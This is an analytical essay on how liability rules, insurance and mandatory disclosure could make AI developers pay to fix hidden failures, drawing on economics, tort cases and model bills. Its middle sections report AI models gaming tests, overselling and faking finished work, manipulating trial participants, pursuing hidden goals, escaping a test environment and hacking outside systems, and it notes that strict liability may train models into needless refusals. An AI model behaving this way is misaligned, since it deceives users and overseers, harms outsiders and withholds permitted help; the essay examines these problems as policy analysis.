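# Liability, insurance and mandatory disclosure as ways to make markets price hidden AI failures

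## Why buyers do not pay for fixes they cannot see

Liability, insurance and mandatory disclosure are three ways to give AI developers a financial reason to prevent harm. Liability makes developers pay for the harm their systems cause, an insurance requirement makes them buy cover for that liability, and mandatory disclosure makes them report incidents and risks to a regulator or the public. The proposals mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and are based on the same view that competition for customers leaves some faults unfixed.

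A hidden failure is a fault in an AI system that its buyers cannot observe, or whose cost falls on people other than the buyer. Examples include a model wrecking a stranger's database once in ten million tasks, and latent misalignment, which is a model's tendency to act against its developer's or users' intentions that has not yet caused harm. A coding assistant that crashes every afternoon does not qualify, because its customers notice within a day and some of them leave. The two conditions in the definition have different causes and partly different remedies.

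### When the buyer cannot see the fault

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) says that companies' incentives to make safe products usually come from market forces, liability law and regulation, and gives reasons to doubt that these are enough for AI. One reason is that customers cannot evaluate a complex machine-learning model, just as ordinary customers cannot evaluate aviation software. Waiting to see which products fail is a bad plan if the first failure is irreversible.

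The underlying economics comes from Akerlof's (1970) model of the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"*, where sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. Buyers therefore pay for average quality. A seller who brings a better car to market raises that average only slightly, and all the sellers share the gain. In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer. At any price *p* in that range, only the owners of cars worth less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which a buyer values at three quarters of *p*. No cars are sold, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

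A developer that repairs a fault buyers cannot check for cannot charge more for the repaired model. This part of Akerlof's argument applies to AI, but the collapse of trade does not, since AI companies do find customers. Akerlof also described institutions that arise to counter the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee shifts the risk to the seller, much as liability does. A brand name works because disappointed customers shop elsewhere next time, which requires them to find out that the product was bad.

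The buyer of a used car does find out how good it is, usually within months. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. The standard examples are medical treatment and car repairs, where the owner may not know whether the engine needed the new part. Much of the work people now ask AI models to do is also a credence good. A firm that commissions a long market analysis from a model may never learn that the model skipped the tedious half of the checking.

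Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested what keeps sellers of such goods honest. In their experiment 936 people played buyers and sellers. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller learned which. The experimenters then switched four conditions on and off in all sixteen combinations:

- whether the seller had to supply a treatment good enough for the buyer's need (they called this liability)
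- whether the seller had to charge for the treatment actually supplied
- whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before
- whether buyers could choose among several sellers

Liability was crucial to efficiency, while reputation did little to improve it. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability, sellers often supplied treatments that did not work, and the market was no more efficient overall.

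That result is surprising if you expect competition to protect quality, but it overstates how well liability works. In the laboratory a liable seller could not under-treat a buyer, and no court enforces its rules that well. The experiment also made it easier for reputation to work, because an under-treated buyer saw afterwards that he had paid for nothing, while a buyer of AI work may not learn even that.

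Disclosure helps when buyers themselves stand to lose. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided whether to delegate tasks to AI systems of uncertain quality. Without disclosure, they relied on AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Partial disclosure helped those who did delegate avoid bad systems, though people still delegated too little even with full disclosure.

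### When the harm lands on someone else

Even a buyer who can see everything has little reason to pay to prevent harm that would fall on a stranger. Economists call this an externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on people outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, gives the example of non-consensual AI-generated intimate imagery, whose victims bear costs that the product's price does not include. It adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace.

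Reputation may give companies little reason to fix failures that hurt only bystanders, and financial regulation offers a fairly clean test of this. For about a decade, British regulators announced each enforcement case only once, after setting the fine, so researchers could compare the fall in a company's share price with the fine. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) started from 341 announcements and excluded those where news had leaked or the penalty was unclear. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when companies had wronged their customers or investors, but share prices did not react when companies had wronged outsiders, for instance by letting criminals launder money.

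Pollution shows much the same pattern. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental law lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties would cost them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reran the analysis on the old data and on newer cases, and again found no significant reputational penalty. AI developers differ from banks and polluters, and a frontier developer might lose staff or political goodwill in ways these studies would miss. Still, I would not rely on reputational penalties to protect bystanders.

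A frontier developer often sells to other companies rather than to the public. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this chain with one model provider and several competing firms that build on its model. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, for example, the agency's reputation suffers but the provider's does not. The provider gains from safety only through the access fees it negotiates, and since the firms keep part of the benefit, it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. It also assumes that accidents cost the firms something, so the provider can underinvest even when a paying customer feels the harm.

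Unobservable quality and harm to outsiders often occur together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a company whose AI agent acts on information that someone has tampered with. The loss may fall on the other party to the deal, who had no way to tell whether the agent was well governed. Audits and certificates help because they are hard for a careless company to fake. But according to the paper, when the harm to outsiders is large and quality is very hard to observe, disclosure alone will not restore the incentive to govern agents well, so liability is needed. That seems right for disclosure to buyers. Disclosure to courts and regulators is different because they can act on behalf of people who bought nothing.

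### Does commercial pressure reach misalignment?

People who worry about AI risk often say that the market will fix capability failures but not misalignment. Customers complain when a model cannot do the job, but not about a disposition to deceive that has never shown itself.

Developers do have a commercial reason to fix some misalignment, because users notice it and find it infuriating. A user in the discussion of *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, an online forum post, described how Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, responded to a failing test by writing a special case that ran only for that test, so the test passed but the bug remained. A developer whose product does this has good reason to train the habit away before customers leave. This is one person's complaint, and it shows annoyance rather than a cancelled subscription, but it is easy to believe that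 such annoyance drives customers away.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes working with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He found that on large or hard-to-check tasks, they oversold their work, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and quite often cheated without making it clear. He thought it about 70% likely that this behaviour would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his, and about 45% likely that it would nearly disappear. He expected it to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work looks like. A developer can collect good training data for tasks its customers can verify, but the improvement may not carry over to tasks they can't.

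More troublingly, he observed that the models seemed to be getting better at making work look good faster than at doing it well. If so, commercial pressure can make matters worse. A company that keeps whichever training methods produce the fewest visible problems will sometimes keep a method that removed the problem, and sometimes one that taught the model to misbehave only where nobody looks.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, counted misalignment only where the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. It therefore missed cases where the developer quietly threw the code away or never noticed the problem. That rule is sensible for a study, but a vendor that learns about its product from complaints will miss the same kinds of failures.

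Leopold Aschenbrenner takes the optimistic side in *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment*, an essay from early 2023. He argues that society cares a great deal about safety and that nobody will let a company deploy a system that many experts give a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Proving alignment could therefore become the main obstacle to selling the most powerful models, which would make that proof worth a lot of money. He points to how quickly the response to covid changed, as most Americans ignored it in February 2020 and were in lockdown weeks later.

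He may well be right about the reaction. But in his account it comes mostly from officials, journalists, employees and nervous board members, and very little from buyers. The essay is best read as a forecast that society will somehow put a price on misalignment, which leaves open how it should do so. The forecast also depends on public doubt, and a fault that nobody suspects will not alarm anyone. The useful distinction is therefore between faults that paying customers notice and faults that they do not, and misalignment includes both kinds.

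### Four kinds of hidden failure

Hidden failures differ in how often they do harm and what evidence they leave, so a remedy that works for one kind can be useless for another. Redwood Research's post includes caricatured futures, with invented place names, that illustrate these kinds well.

- Frequent small harms. A model cheats a little on a great many jobs. Hardly any single loss is worth a lawsuit, but the losses add up and leave statistics. In "Hackistan", cheating of this sort is rampant, often easy to detect afterwards and hard to stamp out.
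- Rare harms with smaller forerunners. The disaster seldom or never happens, but the same fault produces lesser events first. In "Schemeria", models pursue long-run goals of their own, and their developers have repeatedly caught them at it. The 2026 cases in which AI models broke into outside companies' systems fit here, if one reads them as warnings of something larger.
- Rare harms without forerunners. In "Lurkville" the models have similar goals but bide their time. Until they act, the place looks just like "Easyland", where nothing is wrong, and there are no past incidents for anyone to learn from.
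- Diffuse harms with no obvious plaintiff, that is, nobody in a position to sue. In "Slopolis", capable models turn out poor work that looks good, in fields where checking is hard. If shoddy analysis makes a thousand public decisions slightly worse, no citizen can show what he personally lost.

Greenblatt's categories fit only loosely here, because they sort models by their behaviour rather than the harm they do, and because he expects reality to be a blend of them. A fault can also change category, as when one well-documented near-disaster turns Lurkville into Schemeria.

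### A worked example

Suppose a frontier developer discovers a fault in a model it already sells. Over the model's service life there is a 1% chance that the fault will do $20 billion of damage to outsiders, say by disabling the systems of companies that never bought the product. A fix would cost $40 million and cut the chance to 0.2%. (The figures are invented, and no real developer would know the probabilities this well.)

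| | Without the fix | With the fix | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to outsiders | $200 million | $40 million | $160 million |
| Developer's expected lost sales | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |

The second row assumes that the disaster would cost the developer $500 million in sales. The fix is worth four times its price to society but only a tenth of its price to the developer, so the developer does not fix the fault. This can happen without any malice. Engineers at the company may badly want the repair, but they would be asking their employer to give up $36 million for the sake of strangers. The developer would break even only if it expected the disaster to cost it $5 billion.

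Liability would add expected damages to the developer's costs, so the fix could save it up to another $160 million if courts always awarded the full loss and the company could pay $20 billion. Insurance would replace the remote prospect of that award with a premium due now, and an insurer able to tell a repaired model from an unrepaired one could charge less for the repaired one. Disclosure would add no damages of its own, but it would inform buyers, insurers, courts and regulators about the fault, which could raise the $4 million and provide information needed to assign liability and price insurance.

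How much liability adds to a developer's incentive to fix hidden faults depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, a developer pays only for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Refusing to spend $40 million to prevent $160 million of expected harm looks careless, but the victims would first have to discover that the fault and the fix existed. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, so the victims don't have to prove that a fix existed. The developer would owe them damages even if it had installed the fix and the failure had still happened, despite the remaining chance being only 0.2%.

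Joint and several liability applies when more than one party is responsible for a harm, such as a developer and the company that deployed its model. Victims can collect full damages from either one, and whichever pays may then claim a share from the other. If the deploying company is a small firm with no money, the developer ends up paying for both.

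## Strict and joint liability for harm done by AI

The economic case for making companies pay without proof of fault goes back to Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In his model, people choose how much of a risky activity to do and how carefully to do it.

Driving is the usual example. Under negligence, a driver who takes reasonable care owes nothing if he hits a pedestrian anyway, so he has good reason to take that much care. Under strict liability, he pays for every accident he causes, so he takes each precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. If the court has set its standard correctly, he takes the same care under both rules, but he drives less under strict liability. Even careful drivers sometimes kill people, and a careful driver deciding whether to make a trip can ignore that risk under negligence but not under strict liability. Similarly, a careful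 manufacturer under negligence does not pay for the accidents that still happen to strangers, so its product is too cheap and people buy too much of it.

The same reasoning covers care that a court cannot observe. If nobody can show that a company skipped a test, negligence law gives the company no reason to run it. Under strict liability, the company will run any test that is worth its cost, because it pays for an accident whether or not anyone finds out why it happened.

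### Safety choices made inside a laboratory

Frontier developers make many safety choices privately, such as how long to test a model and whether to follow up an odd result. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that this secrecy makes it hard to establish liability after something goes wrong. In its briefing *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" for victims.

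Plaintiffs can demand internal documents once a lawsuit is under way. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan cites the lawsuit over Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself. His family says ChatGPT encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a single week, so someone outside the company learned enough about the evaluation to make that allegation.

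How much this matters depends on how likely victims are to prove negligence. In the earlier example, a $40 million fix would cut expected harm to outsiders from $200 million to $40 million, but save the developer only $4 million in lost sales. Under strict liability with full damages, the developer pays for the fix. Under negligence, a developer that skips the fix owes damages only if the victims can prove that it should have found and repaired the fault. If they have a 10% chance of proving this, skipping the fix costs the developer $20 million in expected damages and $4 million in lost sales. That total of $24 million is less than the $40 million fix, so the developer doesn't repair the fault. It would do so only if the victims had more than an 18% chance of proving their case.

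Negligence liability can therefore be enough if lawyers are reasonably good at getting facts out of laboratories. It does less to limit how widely a developer deploys its model. Even after the fix, the model carries $40 million of expected harm to outsiders. Suppose offering it in a second market would add another $40 million of expected harm and bring in $25 million of profit. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care would gain the $25 million. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the added harm, so it would expect to lose $15 million and would stay out.

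Shavell's model also complicates the case for strict liability. When victims can affect the risk too, no liability rule gets both sides to choose the right amount of activity. A hospital that expects full compensation for a cyberattack has less reason to limit how many of its systems it puts online. A court can reduce the damages paid to a hospital that was careless about security, but that doesn't give the hospital a reason to connect fewer systems.

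### Weil's argument that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

American law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous activities" (the standard example is blasting with explosives). Roughly, these are uncommon activities that carry a high risk of serious harm even when people do them carefully. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil considers treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. He would also have courts take a broad view of which AI harms a developer could have foreseen, and he pairs these changes with punitive damages.

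Weil pressed the point further in a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes. In a negligence case, the court asks which extra precaution the defendant should have taken. Weil argues that some AI failures come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, so the victim cannot point to a missing precaution. On his reading, negligence law does not cover the developer's choice to build and release the model.

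Latent misalignment fits this argument well. A developer that ran every known test and found nothing has probably taken reasonable care. If the model later causes serious harm, its victims may have no negligence claim.

Weil's second argument is about causation. A victim who proves that the developer tested too little must also prove that better testing would have prevented this particular injury. That is hard when nobody can trace how the model arrived at what it did. Strict liability removes this problem because the victim only has to link the harm to the model, not to a specific lapse in making it.

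A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI makes a similar case but limits it, at a minimum, to harm that arises from unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour. The limit is sensible, because few people would want a developer to pay whenever a fraudster used its model to edit an email.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends negligence liability, with reservations. He thinks Weil underestimates it, because courts can treat releasing a dangerous product as careless in itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer who said its model's behaviour was impossible to predict. He found no AI case in which a developer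 had tried this defence. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions.

This is a good answer when the developer knew it was taking a large risk, but it is weaker for hidden failures because the Pennsylvania rule depends on what the company knew or should have known. A developer whose thorough tests found no problems would have a respectable defence, which is the case that worries Weil.

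Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer must pay for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose the second market in the example would also bring $30 million of benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. The total benefit would then be $55 million against $40 million of expected harm, so society would be better off if the developer entered, but strict liability keeps it out.

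The same pressure would affect which requests models answer. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user asks about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses the answer will train its model to refuse far too often. Shavell and Weil have both replied that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that even a heavily subsidised developer would gain by refusing the risky question, so only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would help. He thinks that legislatures are unlikely to create such a subsidy and that running it would take a lot of expertise.

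The objection to strict liability is right for medical questions and most other everyday uses. It has less force if strict liability covers only catastrophes, because ordinary law would then govern cases such as a question about dosage. Ramakrishnan considers a rule limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities and finds the boundary hard to draw. The ability to attack a power grid unaided would qualify, but he asks whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code would, since defenders need it too. A judge would have to weigh risks against benefits, as in a negligence case. Drafters can avoid some of this weighing by basing the rule on the size of the harm.

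To address the problem of proof, he also proposes letting the jury infer that the developer was careless, without further evidence, when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. He calls this the behavioural malfunction doctrine. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took care. Either could raise the victims' chances in the example well above 18%, which would provide much of the benefit of strict liability without holding careful developers liable.

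Negligence law also rarely compensates people for purely financial or emotional harm, so a consumer defrauded by a badly made AI sales agent may have no claim against its developer. Ramakrishnan would have courts fill this gap by borrowing duties from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs. Until they do, many victims of hidden failures will lose their negligence claims, however careless the developer was.

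### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill that the group published in July 2026 for US states to adopt. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, and makes developers strictly liable when a model causes any of the following:

- 100 or more deaths
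- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths, injuries and property damage count whether they come from one event or add up across a developer's models over twelve months. Frequent small harms could therefore qualify in principle, although someone with a modest loss would have to show that everyone's losses together passed the threshold. Near misses do not qualify. Ramakrishnan cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. That incident, though alarming, would probably fall far short of the thresholds.

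The bill applies to developers that control a frontier model and have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The figure is in square brackets, so each state can choose its own. Victims must prove that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless or the model defective. The developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The bill covers development as well as release, so it also applies to models that the company used only internally.

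Liability is joint and several along the "chain of development", which consists of the frontier developers that developed the base model, trained it substantially further, or released its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The act exempts cloud providers, universities, ordinary users and companies that only deploy the model, though victims can still sue them under other laws.

Special rules apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. For five years after release, the developer is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or any model derived from it.

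Finally, the bill voids any contract under which someone other than a frontier developer must indemnify a frontier developer, meaning cover its legal costs. The institute says developers put such terms in customer contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or repair the model. Read literally, the bill would also void the developer's liability insurance, since an insurer also promises to cover those costs. This looks like a drafting slip. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion bill, avoids it by voiding only indemnities from companies in the model's own supply chain.

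### How joint liability divides a loss

The companion bill requires victims to prove that the model was defective, but it extends joint liability to distributors and deployers.

Suppose frontier developer A trains a base model, and frontier developer B trains it further into an agent that manages warehouses. A logistics firm gives the agent more access than it needs, and the agent destroys $2 billion of other companies' property. A court finds that A contributed 50% to the harm, B 30% and the firm 20%. The firm can pay only $50 million. In the table, victims who can collect the full $2 billion from one defendant collect it from A, which then claims what it can from B and the firm.

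| Final payment | Each pays only its own share | Companion bill | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $1,000 million | $1,350 million | $1,250 million |
| Developer B | $600 million | $600 million | $750 million |
| Logistics firm | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| Victims receive | $1,650 million | $2,000 million | $2,000 million |

Without joint liability, the victims lose the $350 million that the firm cannot pay. Under the companion bill, A pays that amount unless the court makes B share it. Under the ARCH Act, the firm pays nothing, and the two developers split the loss five to three, in proportion to their contributions.

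If B were bankrupt as well, A would owe the full $2 billion under the ARCH Act. A therefore has a strong reason to check B's safety practices and finances before selling it a model, and is much better placed to do so than any victim. A may also deal only with large, rich partners, which would hurt competition.

The exemption for deployers also weakens their incentive to prevent harm. The logistics firm could have prevented the accident by restricting the agent's access, but the ARCH Act gives it no reason to do so, which leaves only the threat of an ordinary negligence claim.

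### Bills in Congress and product law in Europe

Proposals in Congress have mostly covered a broader range of harm and been less strict about fault. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products so that people could sue over them. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) quotes Hawley comparing this to suing over a dangerous toy.

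According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), developers could be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express warranty, or under strict liability. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a guide by the law firm Leake & Andersson, describes strict liability as covering unreasonably dangerous defects present when the system was deployed. Despite its name, this ground still requires the victim to show that the product was defective, although circumstantial evidence can be enough. For a design defect, the victim must also show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible, which is difficult if nobody yet knows how to build a model without the fault.

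Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified the system without permission or deliberately misused it. Otherwise they could ask the court to drop them from the case, provided the developer was solvent and subject to the court's jurisdiction. The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm came earlier, and the National Law Review notes that this raises questions of fairness.

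Product liability law also has a gap that matters for frontier AI. Ramakrishnan points out that it covers products a company has sold or distributed. It would not normally cover a model that escaped during internal testing, or one that thieves stole because the developer stored it badly.

The break-ins of 2026 have shifted attention to harm that AI agents do to outsiders. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts put forward a draft called the CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would clarify developers' liability for harm done by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue.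 Reputation protects those third parties least, so the draft addresses the right gap. The CLAIM Act is still a draft, and neither the AI LEAD Act nor the hacking bill has become law.

Some proposals would instead limit developers' liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would shield developers from some lawsuits over large-scale harm if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill's thresholds for such harm include death or serious injury to 100 people and $1 billion of property damage, almost the same as those in the ARCH Act, which takes the opposite approach to developers' liability.

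In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement. The European Union still has the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, victims need not prove carelessness, but they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

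The directive leaves out much of the harm at issue here. Only individuals can claim, and not for property they use solely for work, so a company whose systems an AI agent wrecked would get nothing. Unless a member state has removed the defence, a manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, as with Weil's unpredictable failures.

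### Open-weight developers, small developers and proof of causation

Critics often object that strict liability would put small developers out of business and make open releases impossible. The ARCH Act largely avoids the first problem, because a start-up that adapts someone else's model will rarely have done a training run above the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) suggested strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems and only a presumption of negligence, which the developer could rebut, for the tier below. The AI LEAD Act is harder on small firms because it has no training threshold and its definition of an AI system covers a great deal of ordinary software.

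Open-weight developers have more reason to worry about liability because, once they release a model, they cannot monitor it, correct it or take it back, and a moderately skilled user can remove its safeguards. They would be paying for the acts of strangers they cannot control. Supporters of strict liability can answer that the developer did control the decision to release, and Shavell's argument is about that kind of choice.

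But open release also produces large benefits that the developer does not receive. Outside researchers can study the model's internal workings, and customers depend less on a few large companies. The five-year limit and the requirement that harm be foreseeable reduce the burden but do not remove it. Deterring release is arguably the purpose of the rule when a model could help someone start a pandemic. The choice is harder for a model that finds software flaws, because release might help defenders more than attackers.

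Strict liability also leaves victims to prove that a particular model caused their loss. There may be logs if an attacker used a model through its developer's servers, but there may be no record of which model he used if he downloaded an open-weight one. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives developers a perverse reason to prefer open release, since it makes harm harder to trace to them. Under negligence, choosing the riskier form of release without good reason would at least count against the developer in court.

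He adds that American judges often require less proof of causation when the defendant was plainly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Under strict liability, a court doesn't consider carelessness, so it has less reason to be lenient. Ramakrishnan admits that this is speculative, and a legislature could write a lenient standard of proof into a strict-liability law.

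Better records would help under either rule. The Future of Life Institute's companion bill would make developers keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years, and would let a court presume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case. The ARCH Act has no equivalent, which is strange because victims suing under it still have to prove causation.

A developer's records would not show which open-weight model an attacker had run on their own computer. American courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who had taken it during pregnancy. Many victims could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. A court could try the same with the developers of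 several open-weight models that might each have enabled an attack. The comparison is imperfect, because the companies made DES to the same formula, while one AI model may be far more dangerous than another.

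## Extra damages for near misses

Strict and joint liability work only if a court can order payment and the company can pay. A large enough disaster would make that impossible. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue. Such risks are uninsurable, meaning that the possible loss is too large for any court award or insurance policy to cover. They also leave the developer judgment-proof. Because it could not pay the damages, the threat of them does not fully deter it. If a $50 billion accident would bankrupt a company, the company has no more financial reason to prevent a $5 trillion accident than a $50 billion one.

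Weil proposes that courts collect damages for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm through a fault that could have caused one.

*Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Suppose a factory does $1 million of harm each time it poisons a stream, but the victims trace the poison to the factory only one time in four. Ordinary damages then cost the factory an average of $250,000 per spill, so it spends too little on prevention. If the court instead orders $4 million whenever the victims trace a spill, the factory pays an average of $1 million per spill, which equals the harm. Total damages should be the harm divided by the probability that the injurer pays, so $3 million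 of the $4 million is punitive.

On this theory, it hardly matters how badly the factory's managers behaved. Calandrillo (2012) concludes that deterrence gives courts no reason to require reprehensible conduct before awarding punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell also warned that punitive damages against a corporation often fall on its shareholders and customers rather than the guilty employees. That is a drawback if the aim is punishment, but Weil's aim is to make a developer's costs and prices reflect the risk.

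The factory calculation doesn't work for an uninsurable catastrophe. The probability that the developer pays is zero, so multiplying the damages has no effect on what it can expect to pay. Weil would therefore charge the missing damages for near misses instead.

### Weil's formula

In the Noema magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with a risk of extreme side effects. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, but instead of telling its human overseers, it manipulates people into taking part. Some participants fall badly ill and sue. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this, so the system was misaligned, and its misalignment came to light early and with fairly limited harm. A system that better understood its situation might have served its users faithfully until it had a chance to break free of human control.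 The companies could not have been confident that they weren't deploying a system like that, so Weil would make them pay extra damages for the risk.

He gives the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a forum post:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the uninsurable harm that a reasonable developer would have expected when it trained or deployed the system. For a single possible catastrophe, this is its probability times its size.
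- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm expected from what the developer did, so CP / CT is the plaintiff's share.
- EP is an elasticity. It measures how far the uninsurable risk falls when the developer takes steps to prevent this plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
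- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, works through the clinical trial example with numbers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm, so N is $2 billion. Each plaintiff suffered 1% of the participants' total harm, and so receives 1% of N, or $20 million, on top of the $100,000.

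The elasticities cancel out in that example because everyone suffered the same kind of injury. Suppose instead that the system lied to fifty participants, while the other fifty fell ill because an ordinary software bug doubled their doses. Training a model not to lie might reduce the risk of catastrophe in proportion (an elasticity of 1), while fixing the bug would reduce it much less (say 0.2). The average elasticity is 0.6, so each participant who was lied to receives about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million. The developer then has much more to gain from preventing lies than dosing errors, which is what Weil wants.

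The total is still $2 billion, however, because the elasticity term as written only changes how the money is divided among plaintiffs. The developer would owe just as much if every injury were only weakly connected to the catastrophe, even though preventing those injuries would do little for anyone's safety.

### What each near miss must carry

Suppose that deploying a model creates a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected uninsurable harm is $500 million. The developer also expects a 50% chance of a compensable near miss that would do $10 million of harm. For the developer's expected punitive damages to equal $500 million, the near miss must carry $1 billion in punitive damages.

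Weil's formula gives the same answer if CT means expected harm, as he defines it. A 50% chance of $10 million in harm makes CT $5 million. The plaintiffs' combined harm of $10 million is twice that, so the award is twice $500 million, or $1 billion. But he also says that estimating CT is "really just a matter of" counting the compensable harm the system has actually done. That would make CT $10 million and the award $500 million, and with a 50% chance of owing it, the developer would expect to pay only $250 million. The shortfall grows as the near miss becomes less likely, and at a 1% chance the developer would expect to pay 1% of what it should. The clinical trial figures have the same flaw, since $20 million each is enough only if the trial was certain to go wrong.

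A more serious weakness of the scheme is that a developer may be able to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a real fix costs $200 million and halves both risks. A cosmetic patch, such as teaching the model not to lie to people who are likely to notice, costs $20 million and prevents nine in ten near misses but doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe. The table leaves out compensatory damages, which are small here.

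| Developer's choice | Near misses expected | Expected catastrophic harm | Punitive damages per near miss | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | $500 million | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Real fix | 0.25 | $250 million | $1 billion | $450 million |
| Patch, and the jury keeps the old figure | 0.05 | $500 million | $1 billion | $70 million |
| Patch, and the jury recalculates | 0.05 | $500 million | $10 billion | $520 million |
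| Patch that prevents every near miss | 0 | $500 million | none | $20 million |

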